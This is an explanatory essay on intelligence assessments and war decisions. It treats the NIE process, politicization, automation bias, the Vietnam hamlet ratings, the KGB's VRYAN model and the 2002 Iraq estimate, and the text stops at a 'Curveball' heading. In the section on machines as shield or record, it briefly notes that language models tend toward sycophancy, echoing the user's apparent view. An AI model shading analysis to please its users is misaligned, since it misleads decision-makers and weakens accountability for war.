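# AI-generated intelligence analysis and accountability for war decisions

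## How intelligence reaches a war decision, and how blame can move

An intelligence assessment is a judgement that an intelligence service gives decision-makers about what is true or likely. Governments rely on these assessments when they consider going to war, and officers rely on them when they choose targets. Software now performs some of the steps from raw information to judgement, and any such step is called machine analysis here. The software can be a simple scoring formula or a large language model, which is an AI system that is trained on text and can summarise documents, answer questions and draft reports.

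Long before computers, leaders could press their advisers for a convenient answer, believe the reports they liked and blame the advice when the war went badly. Machine analysis may make this easier because a machine is easy to blame, but it may also make it harder because software can keep records. The issue is accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it.

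### From collection to decision

No president can sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or count another country's missiles. In the CIA journal article *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which leaders hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service that watches and interprets for them.

Suppose a president asks whether a hostile state is about to attack an ally. Satellites photograph barracks, listening stations intercept calls, and case officers question the people they have recruited. This produces far more material than analysts can review, so software sorts much of it first. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes machine learning and computer vision that mine the data from technical collection and pick out irregularities in overhead imagery. The National Security Agency, which intercepts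 communications, wants more of this, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Analysts may never see a photograph that the software ranks low, so the software can shape an assessment before anyone starts writing it.

An analyst then has to work out what the material means. For the largest questions the American agencies write a joint judgement, the National Intelligence Estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an explainer from about 2008, sets out the steps:

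1. A senior official, a congressional committee chair or a senior commander asks for an estimate, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, authorises it.
2. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the director, fixes the questions, the drafters and the timetable.
3. A lead drafter writes the text. Experts from the agencies comment on it, and their representatives meet to go through it together.
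4. The CIA's clandestine service vets the sources.
5. The council reviews the final draft, and a board of senior agency representatives approves it.

As many as seventeen agencies and departments take part in an intelligence estimate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* warns that coordination can be lengthy. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months, but the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks.

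Reviewers check the text against written rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and weigh other explanations. It also defines probability terms, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95. Policy preferences may not influence judgements, and an analyst who thinks they have can complain confidentially to an ombuds. The rules are based on a 2004 law, and the director approved a revised version in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

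Software came late to this part of the process. As recently as 2024, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a report by the American research institute SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, found that managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Senior officials have since become more willing to adopt it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026). According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took on the White House's AI portfolio in October, so the official whose office polices the objectivity of analysis now also leads on AI policy.

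The final stage is the briefing. The most important judgements go into the President's Daily Brief, and the decision is then the president's. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who build AI-based analysis teams, points out that the finished document usually omits the rival hypotheses an analyst considered and the doubts about a source. Some people in the profession want to merge the stages altogether. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes using AI to run collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. That would be quicker, but the slow stage is also when another agency can object.

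### Going to war and striking a target

The president had to decide whether to go to war, but most of what researchers know about machines in war concerns decisions like a battery commander's about whether to fire. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) criticize scholars and diplomats for concentrating on weapons and target-recommendation software while neglecting the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to use force at all. The two kinds of decision also fall under different law, since the UN Charter governs the resort to force and international humanitarian law governs how it is used.

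Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter decisions to go to war. An automated defence might retaliate without human input, for instance against a cyberattack. More plausibly, leaders will consult a decision-support system, software that gathers information and recommends an action which a person may accept or reject. Contractors have reportedly tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks, including one that predicts attacks by the Taliban. AI can already influence war decisions indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis. Erskine and Miller call more direct use "imminent and inevitable", although they concede that the forecast is speculative.

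Evidence about the battery commander applies only partly to the cabinet. The cabinet often has weeks to decide, while the commander may have seconds. The commander also usually finds out what he hit, but a government that attacks first because its analysts expected an invasion may never learn whether the invasion was coming.

### Bending an assessment, and believing one

Politicization means bending an assessment to suit what leaders want. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar extends the term to how leaders use intelligence in public, even when the assessment itself is sound. In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting rebels in a border province, and the government has promised that the war is nearly won.

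Direct pressure is the crudest method. A general might, for example, tell his analyst to cut the rebel count from 9,000 to 5,000 before the minister arrives. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls a morning in Baghdad in March 2005 when a general who was due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at her laptop and deleted the graph that showed attacks rising. Curlee, then a junior CIA analyst and now a fierce critic of the second Trump administration, printed the new version. Pillar thinks such pressure is uncommon and often fails, because everyone involved recognises it as improper.

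Pillar thinks self-censorship does far more damage than direct orders. Nobody tells the analyst what to write, but she has heard the minister's speeches, and she writes 5,000 when her evidence supports 9,000. Pillar's historical example is an estimate from 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, which said that the Soviet Union would probably not bring nuclear missiles to Cuba. The analysts who wrote it knew that the Kennedy administration had publicly played down the possibility. The mistake weakened the CIA's director, John McCone, at the White House. Some months later he sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told his analysts to listen to the optimists. The draft proved right, and McCone apologised.

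Leaders can also use an unaltered assessment selectively. For example, the minister could receive an honest report and read parliament only the paragraph on rebel desertions. Pillar observes that intelligence services can hardly object, because they work for these leaders.

People can misjudge intelligence even when nobody is pressuring them. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and believing evidence that fits what one already thinks. A general who is sure of victory might take a quiet week as proof that the rebels are beaten and a bloody one as their final effort. Erskine and Miller describe automation bias as a tendency to trust, accept and follow what a computer produces. It can make people act on wrong advice, as when an artillery officer shells a farmhouse that the software labels a rebel command post, although his own patrol stopped there that morning and saw no rebels. It can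 also make them fail to act, as when a duty officer watches a column of trucks cross his screen and does nothing because no alert has come. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. A captain whose software misplaced a minefield last month might ignore its next warning and drive his company into a minefield that it has marked accurately.

Whether rejecting AI advice is sensible caution or aversion depends only on whether the advice is correct. The managers who restricted generative AI in 2024 may have been averse to it, but SCSP and ASPI based their arguments largely on what future systems would be able to do, which does not show that the managers misjudged the tools they had. These habits are also hard to tell apart from outside. Confirmation bias can lead a leader to quote the AI when it agrees with him and call it unreliable when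 it does not, which will look like automation bias one week and algorithm aversion the next.

### Who caused it, who is liable and who answers

If the shells on the farmhouse kill a family, the engineer who trained the software on poor images, the analyst who passed on the label and the officer who gave the order all helped to cause the deaths. The law may hold only the officer or his commander liable. Whether anyone faces an inquiry or loses a post is a separate question. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson uses "responsibility" for having contributed to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it or suffer sanctions. He argues that accountability should follow responsibility.

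In large organisations, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is often hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. His later article gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose 567-page report held no individual to account. One of the commission's co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. On management, the report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which did not identify who had failed to share it. It also helps little when a leader "takes responsibility", because, as Thompson notes, such leaders typically suffer little for it and the search for others often stops there. Machine analysis adds more hands, among them the vendor, the programmers and whoever set the threshold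 for an alert.

Madeleine Elish, who studies automation, expects blame to fall on a specific target. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a human operator who is blamed when a system he barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas this operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. A relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had let a clogging fault continue for weeks. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, with 228 people aboard, was similar. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot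 handed over control, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish does not claim this always happens. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already established where the fault lay. A crumple zone is therefore more likely when the news breaks immediately and someone visible seemed to be in control.

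Taken alone, Thompson's argument predicts that nobody is held responsible, and Elish's predicts that the person nearest the controls is blamed. Elish's conditions suggest that her argument should apply to a strike, which usually has an officer who approved it. Thompson's problem of many hands seems to fit a decision for war better, because that decision rests on an estimate produced by many agencies. Both can also be true of a single disaster, if a captain loses his command while everyone above him escapes blame because so many people were involved.

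### The machine as shield or as record

Blame-shifting means moving blame for a decision from those who made it to someone or something else. One hypothesis is that machine analysis is ideal for this, because it gives leaders an adviser that nobody can dismiss, demote or put on trial. Erskine and Miller fear that people who mistake a fluent model for a thinking agent will imagine that it can bear responsibility, which lets its users "off the moral hook". Their view that language models merely imitate judgement is open to dispute, but the fear does not depend on it, since even a model that reasoned superbly would have nothing to lose. A model's reasoning is also hard to question. The Cipher Brief's practitioners, who are enthusiastic about AI, warn that a model's explanation of its conclusion is not a faithful record of how it got there. Human analysts also misremember their reasoning, but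 a committee can question them under oath.

The rival hypothesis is that machine analysis leaves a record. Software can log what went in, which version ran and what came out. It also has no career to protect, and most of what Pillar and Curlee describe works through analysts' careers. An inquiry can't question a human analyst as he was before the war, but it can run the same material through the same model again, then reword the question or remove one doubtful report and see whether the answer changes.

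Both hypotheses are open to doubt. The first needs evidence that machines are worse than the human arrangement, which, as the commission of 2004 demonstrated, can shield everyone from blame without software. The second assumes that somebody keeps the logs and the old version of the model, and lets an investigator examine them. The Cipher Brief's practitioners promise an auditable log, but it is mainly a log of human judgements, because they do not trust the model to supply its own, and they admit that a long track record does not yet exist. A model is also not independent just because it has no career, since language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold. This could produce much the same text as Pillar's self-censorship, with no fear involved. The companies that build the models also have government contracts to protect.

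Only actual decisions can settle the matter, and four questions help to sort them.

1. What did the analysis say? The wording matters, along with the stated probability and any dissent, before anyone shortened it. A sound estimate that a minister misquotes is a different failure from a wrong one.
2. Who wanted which answer? Ministers and commanders may have had a preference, and so may the agency or the firm that supplied the software. An error that suited nobody is poor evidence of politicization.
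3. Who believed it, and why? The useful test is whether the same people would have accepted the opposite answer from the same source. If so, they trusted the machine. If not, they trusted themselves.
4. Who answered for the result? Somebody may have explained the decision in public, lost a post or faced a court, or nobody may have. If machines are shields, leaders will point to the system and keep their jobs. If they are records, investigators will use the logs to find the person who decided.

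## Two early computer systems: the Vietnam hamlet ratings and the KGB's war-warning model

In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, asked the CIA for a computer system to measure progress in the Vietnamese countryside. American troops were fighting a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong, on behalf of the South Vietnamese government, and there was no front line from which to judge who was winning. Advisers in the provinces typed long narrative reports that few commanders read. According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, two programmers, Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman, and a CIA officer, George Allen, designed a replacement, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in two weeks. It ran from January 1967 until 1973.

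In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. As with the American hamlet ratings in Vietnam, officials turned thousands of observations into a single score and passed it to people who made decisions about war. Both systems did little more than weight and combine the observations, so it is fairly easy to see where human judgement came in.

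### Grading 11,000 hamlets

South Vietnam had more than 11,000 hamlets, small settlements grouped into villages. Each of about 235 districts had an American officer as adviser, who graded every hamlet there each month on eighteen indicators, three in each of six categories: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, the government's forces, local administration, health and schooling, and the economy. Grades ran from E, the worst, to A. On the indicator for economic programmes, a hamlet got an E if none had started and an A if most were well advanced.

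The system then averaged the eighteen grades into one. If an A counts as 5 points and an E as 1, a hamlet with twelve Bs and six Cs averages 3.67, which is closest to a B. Clerks in Saigon recorded each hamlet on a punch card, and the machine printed tables and maps with a letter for every hamlet. Staff calculated the national figure as the share of the population living in hamlets rated C or better. Clark and Wyman had designed the system with such a "nationwide indicator of progress" in mind.

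The computer only did the arithmetic, so the ratings depended on what the adviser knew. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) examined this in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* for the US Army, which had hired their firm, the Simulmatics Corporation. They questioned advisers in forty districts, eighteen of whom knew some Vietnamese. Of the six advisers with eighty or more hamlets to grade, only one visited at least four-fifths of them. Of the eleven who thought their districts insecure, seven visited fewer than three-fifths of their hamlets. Advisers therefore saw the least of the places where the grade was most in doubt. For information about hamlets they had not visited, they asked Vietnamese officials, especially the district chief, who may have had his own reasons to report good news.

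### The claim of progress

By the summer of 1967, pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, had become a major part of American strategy. Officials had reorganised the US mission three times in fifteen months, mainly to improve pacification, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Robert Komer, who ran the programme, needed to show results. President Johnson's administration wanted one simple measure, and Belcher thinks this wish misled both officials and the public.

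On 1 December 1967, a reporter in Saigon pointed out to Komer that the Americans claimed 500,000 more people were secure than in 1966, and that about the same number of villagers had gone into refugee camps over the year. Komer replied that it was "a matter of the definition of a refugee" and acknowledged that people who moved into a secure area improved the count.

Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 6,000 of them in secure hamlets. Aircraft bomb a contested hamlet, and its 1,000 inhabitants flee to a camp beside an army post. The secure share of the population rises from 60 to 70 per cent, although no hamlet has become safer. The percentage would mislead even if every adviser had reported honestly. Allen, the CIA officer on the design team, said in 1985 that the system had started with 13,000 hamlets and that about 2,000 had disappeared, largely because American bombing had emptied or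 destroyed them.

Komer also conceded that a hamlet might look secure because its fighting men were away or dead, regardless of what the remaining villagers thought of the government. Presenting such a figure as progress is politicization in Pillar's wider sense.

Two months later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam, and the ratings had given no warning. A monthly survey of hamlets perhaps could not have been expected to predict the offensive, but the failure destroyed much of the public's trust in the numbers. In December 1968 John Tunney, a member of Congress, reported that the system could not give an accurate picture and described it as "garbage in, garbage out". Advisers left after twelve months, taking what they had learned with them, and villagers were afraid to talk to a foreign soldier about security.

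### Did the advisers inflate their grades?

Pool and colleagues began fieldwork in August 1967, before Tet, to check whether the ratings were inflated. They sent students from Saigon University to interview 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. They then used the interviews to grade the hamlets on the same criteria as the advisers. To compare the two sets of grades, they calculated how closely they agreed in ordering the hamlets from bad to good, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

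| Advisers' grades compared with grades from | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own reading of the interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

They concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to the district level, and reasonably reliable on security trends. The table gives them some support on security, but less overall. Advisers and villagers came within one letter grade of each other in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 per cent, because about four-fifths of the sampled hamlets were already rated B or C. The advisers agreed best with the hamlet chiefs, but nearly half of the advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as a source, so part of that agreement may be the same person's opinion counted twice. The students could not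 work in hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the system was not tested where the government was weakest.

Advisers were also more optimistic than the other sources. In seven of the twenty-eight districts that could be compared, their grades averaged more than one letter higher than the researchers' own, and in only one district did they average more than one letter lower. The advisers were more optimistic about schools, clinics and public works, but if anything slightly more pessimistic than the other sources about security.

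Pool and colleagues nevertheless found no inflation, by which they meant deliberate upgrading to please superiors. They had promised the advisers anonymity, and only one of the forty said he considered how the officer rating him would receive his grades. Officers at province headquarters denied using the grades to judge an adviser's performance, and grades did not climb steadily over an adviser's tour. These tests are reasonable, but they would miss an adviser who graded too high throughout his tour. They also rely heavily on officers' accounts of their own motives, and an analyst who censors himself in the way Pillar describes may not know he is doing it.

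Few commanders took much notice of the grades in 1967. Pool and the other evaluators wanted commanders to take more interest, but feared that advisers would interpret this as "a call to show progress rather than reality". They recommended that the army tell raters to reward candour. Their evidence suggested that advisers graded fairly honestly partly because their immediate superiors did not care about the system.

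### The 1970 revision

The Pentagon's remedy was to take the grading away from the advisers. It hired a consulting firm to design a new version, which ran as a pilot in 1969 and came into full use in 1970. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how it worked. Advisers now answered 169 questions about such things as whether a guerrilla squad operated in the village, whether the local government collected taxes and whether children could go to primary school. A mainframe computer produced the grade as follows:

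1. The program divided most of the questions among nineteen topics. For each topic it began by treating the five grades, A to E, as equally likely.
2. Each answer shifted those probabilities. The size of the shift came from a table of estimates of how often a hamlet of each grade would give that answer.
3. The program multiplied the points for each grade (5 for an A, 1 for an E) by its probability, added the results and rounded the sum to a whole number.
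4. It combined the nineteen rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down.

The second step uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. Each grade's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that a hamlet of that grade would get that answer. In an invented example, the question is whether guerrillas entered the hamlet last month, and the table gives the answer "no" a chance of 80 per cent in an A hamlet, 60 in a B, 40 in a C, 20 in a D and zero in an E. Since the grades start out equally likely, dividing each figure by their total, 200, gives the new probabilities: 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. The score is 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.0, a B. If "no" had been equally likely in all five kinds of hamlet, the score would have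 stayed at 3, a C.

The numbers in these tables were opinions. For at least one topic, the designers surveyed military officers, and the survey began by telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates differed widely. The designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. They then classified the tables, so the advisers who answered the questions did not know how their answers affected the ratings.

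This probably reduced political pressure at the lowest level, because an adviser who wanted to turn a C into a B no longer knew which answers would do it. If advisers had found a way to push hamlets over the line between grades, there should be an unusual number of hamlets just above it, but Dell and Querubin found no such cluster. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that advisers feigned progress by improving their answers over time. But scores tended to fall over the years Dell and Querubin studied, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale inflation. This evidence doesn't rule out that some advisers shaded every answer a little or guessed about places they had not visited.

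After the revision, senior officials who controlled the tables and the rules for combining topics could change the ratings of thousands of hamlets at once, which had not been possible before. Between 1970 and 1971, officials changed the combining rules to give economic topics less influence. A simplified example shows what such a change can do. A hamlet has three scores, each out of five, and a combined score of 3.5 or more counts as "secure", while anything from 2.5 up to 3.5 counts as "contested".

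| | Score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 | 40% | 70% |
| Local government | 3 | 30% | 20% |
| Economy | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| **Result** | | **3.1, contested** | **3.6, secure** |

The old weights give a sum of 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.1, and the new ones give 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.6, although nothing in the hamlet has changed. The new weights may well be better, since a poor market is weak evidence of who controls the hamlet at night. But a minister who sees only the national percentage can't tell whether the guerrillas left or someone changed the weights, and the adviser can't object to weights he has never seen.

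The 1971 revision moved judgement into the weights, where the people who knew the hamlets could not see it. There is no evidence that anyone made the change to improve the figures. Whether the pressure to improve them also moved to the weights would depend on who had access to the weights and who checked them.

### From score to air strike

Pool and colleagues warned in 1968 that the ratings were not reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet, but air war planners later used the revised ratings that way. As the number of missions grew, the military cut back the detailed questions a planner had to answer before allocating a mission. The hamlet's grade became one of several factors he considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

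Dell and Querubin used the rounding of scores to measure how the grades influenced bombing. A topic score of 4.49 became a 4 and a score of 4.51 became a 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could get different final grades. Planners saw only the final whole number, and they bombed hamlets just below a cutoff more often than those just above it. This gap did not appear during the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the grades but staff did not distribute them. Planners were therefore reacting to the printed grade, which is better evidence that they trusted the machine than interviews with them would be.

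An average amount of bombing raised the probability of a guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points compared with no bombing. The worse security then lowered the village's next grade, which made further bombing more likely. The air force's favourite measures, missions flown and tons dropped, would not have revealed this because they measured effort. The counts of targets struck that officials offered as a sign of success in 2026 also measured effort.

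### Who answered for the ratings

Tunney mainly criticised the sources of the data, which were advisers on short tours and frightened villagers. This somewhat resembles Elish's crumple zone, because the people who had decided to sum up the war in one percentage were further from the data collection and drew less criticism. The Pentagon responded with new versions of the software. Komer moved to the research institute RAND and defended his programme. In *Impact of Pacification on Insurgency in South Vietnam*, Komer (1970) admitted that the programme had flaws but credited it with at least immediately improving the government's ability to cope. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, Komer (1972) turned to the "institutional constraints" on American and South Vietnamese performance. That may be a fair diagnosis, but it leaves no particular person accountable.

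The computer system did leave a record, though mostly by luck. The data tapes survived because lawyers in a case involving IBM had subpoenaed them, and Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. With both, they could reproduce every rounded score, which no one could do with an adviser's impressions from 1967. But they did this more than forty years after the war, too late to help hold anyone to account.

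### A score for the Soviet Union

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the committee that governed the Soviet Union, that the balance between the superpowers had become too complicated to assess properly without a computer. The Politburo approved the KGB's model, which went into operation in 1979. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the American president on intelligence. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. Its report became public in October 2015, after the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, had pressed for its release for twelve years. Censors have blacked out many of the report's sources.

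The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for surprise nuclear missile attack. Its database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The Politburo received a monthly report.

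| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The result for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan or that the military had tied the model to its operations.

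According to the Board, the score measured power, and it was dangerous because the KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. A weak Soviet economy therefore counted as a sign of approaching war, whatever the American government was planning. If the Soviet score was 60 and American power then grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall to 45, because the scale fixes the United States at 100.

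The model may have been right that the Soviet Union was vulnerable to a surprise attack. American analysts later ran similar simulations, from which the Board concluded that Soviet forces, if surprised, could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But more data on Soviet vulnerability could not have shown that the United States intended to attack.

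There is little sign that anyone wanted this answer. Some in the KGB had hoped at first that technical progress would raise the score, but the monthly reports were bad news. So this doesn't look like the politicization Curlee saw in Baghdad, where a general deleted an unwelcome graph. Any explanation of why the leaders might have believed the result is an inference. The Board suspected that the model appealed to them because it put a number on a confusing situation and almost all of them were engineers by training. Soviet military doctrine also held that whoever struck first had a great advantage. But the Board admitted that it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

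### Reports to order

The KGB also sent its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. This effort is usually called RYaN, although the Board used the longer name for both the effort and the computer model. Headquarters gave the KGB station in the United States such extensive requirements that the station set up a large unit to meet them. The FBI did not notice the unit, but it saw Soviet agents take more interest in American military plans from 1982, and Czechoslovak intelligence do the same in 1983 and 1984.

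Oleg Gordievsky, the second in command at the KGB's London station, was secretly working for Britain and later defected. In his account, officers in London had orders to find preparations for war and sent home alarming information that they did not believe, because headquarters had asked for it and nobody wanted to risk his career by questioning the premise. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled in his memoirs that he thought the exercise was a waste of time but carried it out because the orders were not open to discussion.

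These recollections come from two men who had good reason, after the Cold War, to distance themselves from a Soviet blunder. The Board's findings support their account of what headquarters demanded, but not of what the officers privately thought. Still, their story resembles Pillar's account of the American analysts of 1962, with the direction reversed. In their story, KGB officers who knew that their government feared a threat found one.

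American intelligence may have unintentionally added to the alarm. The FBI told the Board that some double agents, who pretended to spy for Moscow while under American control, had handed over material that could suggest plans for a first strike. The Board never learned what the 40,000 items were, so it isn't known whether any of this material, or any of the officers' reports, reached the computer.

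### How close did it come to war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. The American officers in charge of the exercise noticed unusual activity and did nothing. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

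In two special estimates, in May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they judged Soviet statements to the contrary to be propaganda. They had sensible reasons for this view. The Soviet government was trying to stop NATO from stationing new American missiles in Western Europe, and talk of war might frighten Western voters into opposing the missiles. Soviet leaders might also have exaggerated the threat to excuse a failing economy or to win a struggle among themselves.

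The Board's best argument against the propaganda theory is that Soviet officials were saying much the same things in secret, where the audience for propaganda could not hear them. General Kryuchkov, who headed the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, had told key subordinates that they must work to prevent an American surprise attack. The navy had shortened the readiness times of its missile submarines. American intelligence knew of both by 1984, and the officer responsible for warning set out many of these facts in a memorandum in June. The CIA's director, William Casey, sent it to the president, yet the August estimate repeated the May one almost word for word. The Board accused the analysts of explaining away whatever did not fit their view, which is a fair description of confirmation bias in work that involved no computer. By 1988 the analysts had moved somewhat closer to the Board's view.

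People often confuse the claim that some Soviet leaders truly feared an American attack in 1983 with the claim that the two sides nearly went to war. The evidence for the first is much stronger. The National Security Archive holds that the Board's report settles it, and the secret orders make it hard to disagree, although the Board itself offered only a "plausible interpretation" and did not want the last word. On the second claim, The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, by an analyst who had studied the American documents, puts the world on the edge of the "nuclear abyss". The Board wrote more cautiously that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. An order to watch for an attack shows that a government thinks one is possible, and an alert shows that it is taking precautions, but neither shows that anyone was about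 to fire. The model's reported result for 1984 was still five points above the critical threshold.

The Board thought the analysts could have done better even without knowing which explanation was right. It wanted them to give each explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and another for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have judged propaganda the most likely explanation. But if the Soviet fear was real and the United States ignored it, the result could have been nuclear war, and the president needed to hear that too. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but the reader can see and dispute them.

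### Who answered for the war scare

By March 1985 three successive Soviet leaders, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, had died, as had the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. Kryuchkov, who had pressed his officers to look for the attack, became head of the entire KGB in 1988.

In the United States, the Board said its criticism of the 1984 estimates was largely procedural, and it recommended a review of how the agencies understood Soviet decisions. Its report stayed secret for 25 years. Nobody publicly used the computer as an excuse, because hardly anyone outside the two governments' intelligence services knew it existed.

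## Iraq, 2002–2003: a wrong assessment made by people

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders had said that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear programme. After the invasion an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had not tried to revive its nuclear programme since.

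People gathered the reports, argued over them and wrote the mistaken assessment of Iraq. The case is a useful comparison because it shows how badly an assessment can go wrong, and how well leaders can escape blame, without any machine analysis.

### What the agencies told the president

In September 2002, when Congress was already debating military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to that subject, according to "The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate", a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The drafters circulated a text on 23 September, met the agencies' analysts for one day on 25 September and received final approval on 1 October. They skipped the outside review.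 According to the report, the vice-chairman of the National Intelligence Council told Senate staff that outside reviewers would only have been an "amen chorus".

The main judgements of the National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), compare with the later search as follows.

| Weapons | Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | Finding after the invasion |
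|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq has them, probably 100 to 500 tonnes, and is making more | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has them and can make more in mobile laboratories | High | Iraq probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no mobile laboratories |
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |

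The analysts had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the Gulf War the agencies discovered that its nuclear programme had been far more advanced than they had thought. Iraq then deceived UN inspectors for years. The WMD Commission (2005), appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, nevertheless found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

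The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq faults analysts for turning their suspicion of hidden weapons into a presumption that had to be disproved, not for the suspicion itself. When inspectors failed to find the suspected mobile laboratories, a CIA memorandum for a senior official cited this as a sign that they were "well hidden". Analysts who reasoned this way could not treat a failed search as evidence that the laboratories did not exist.

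### Curveball

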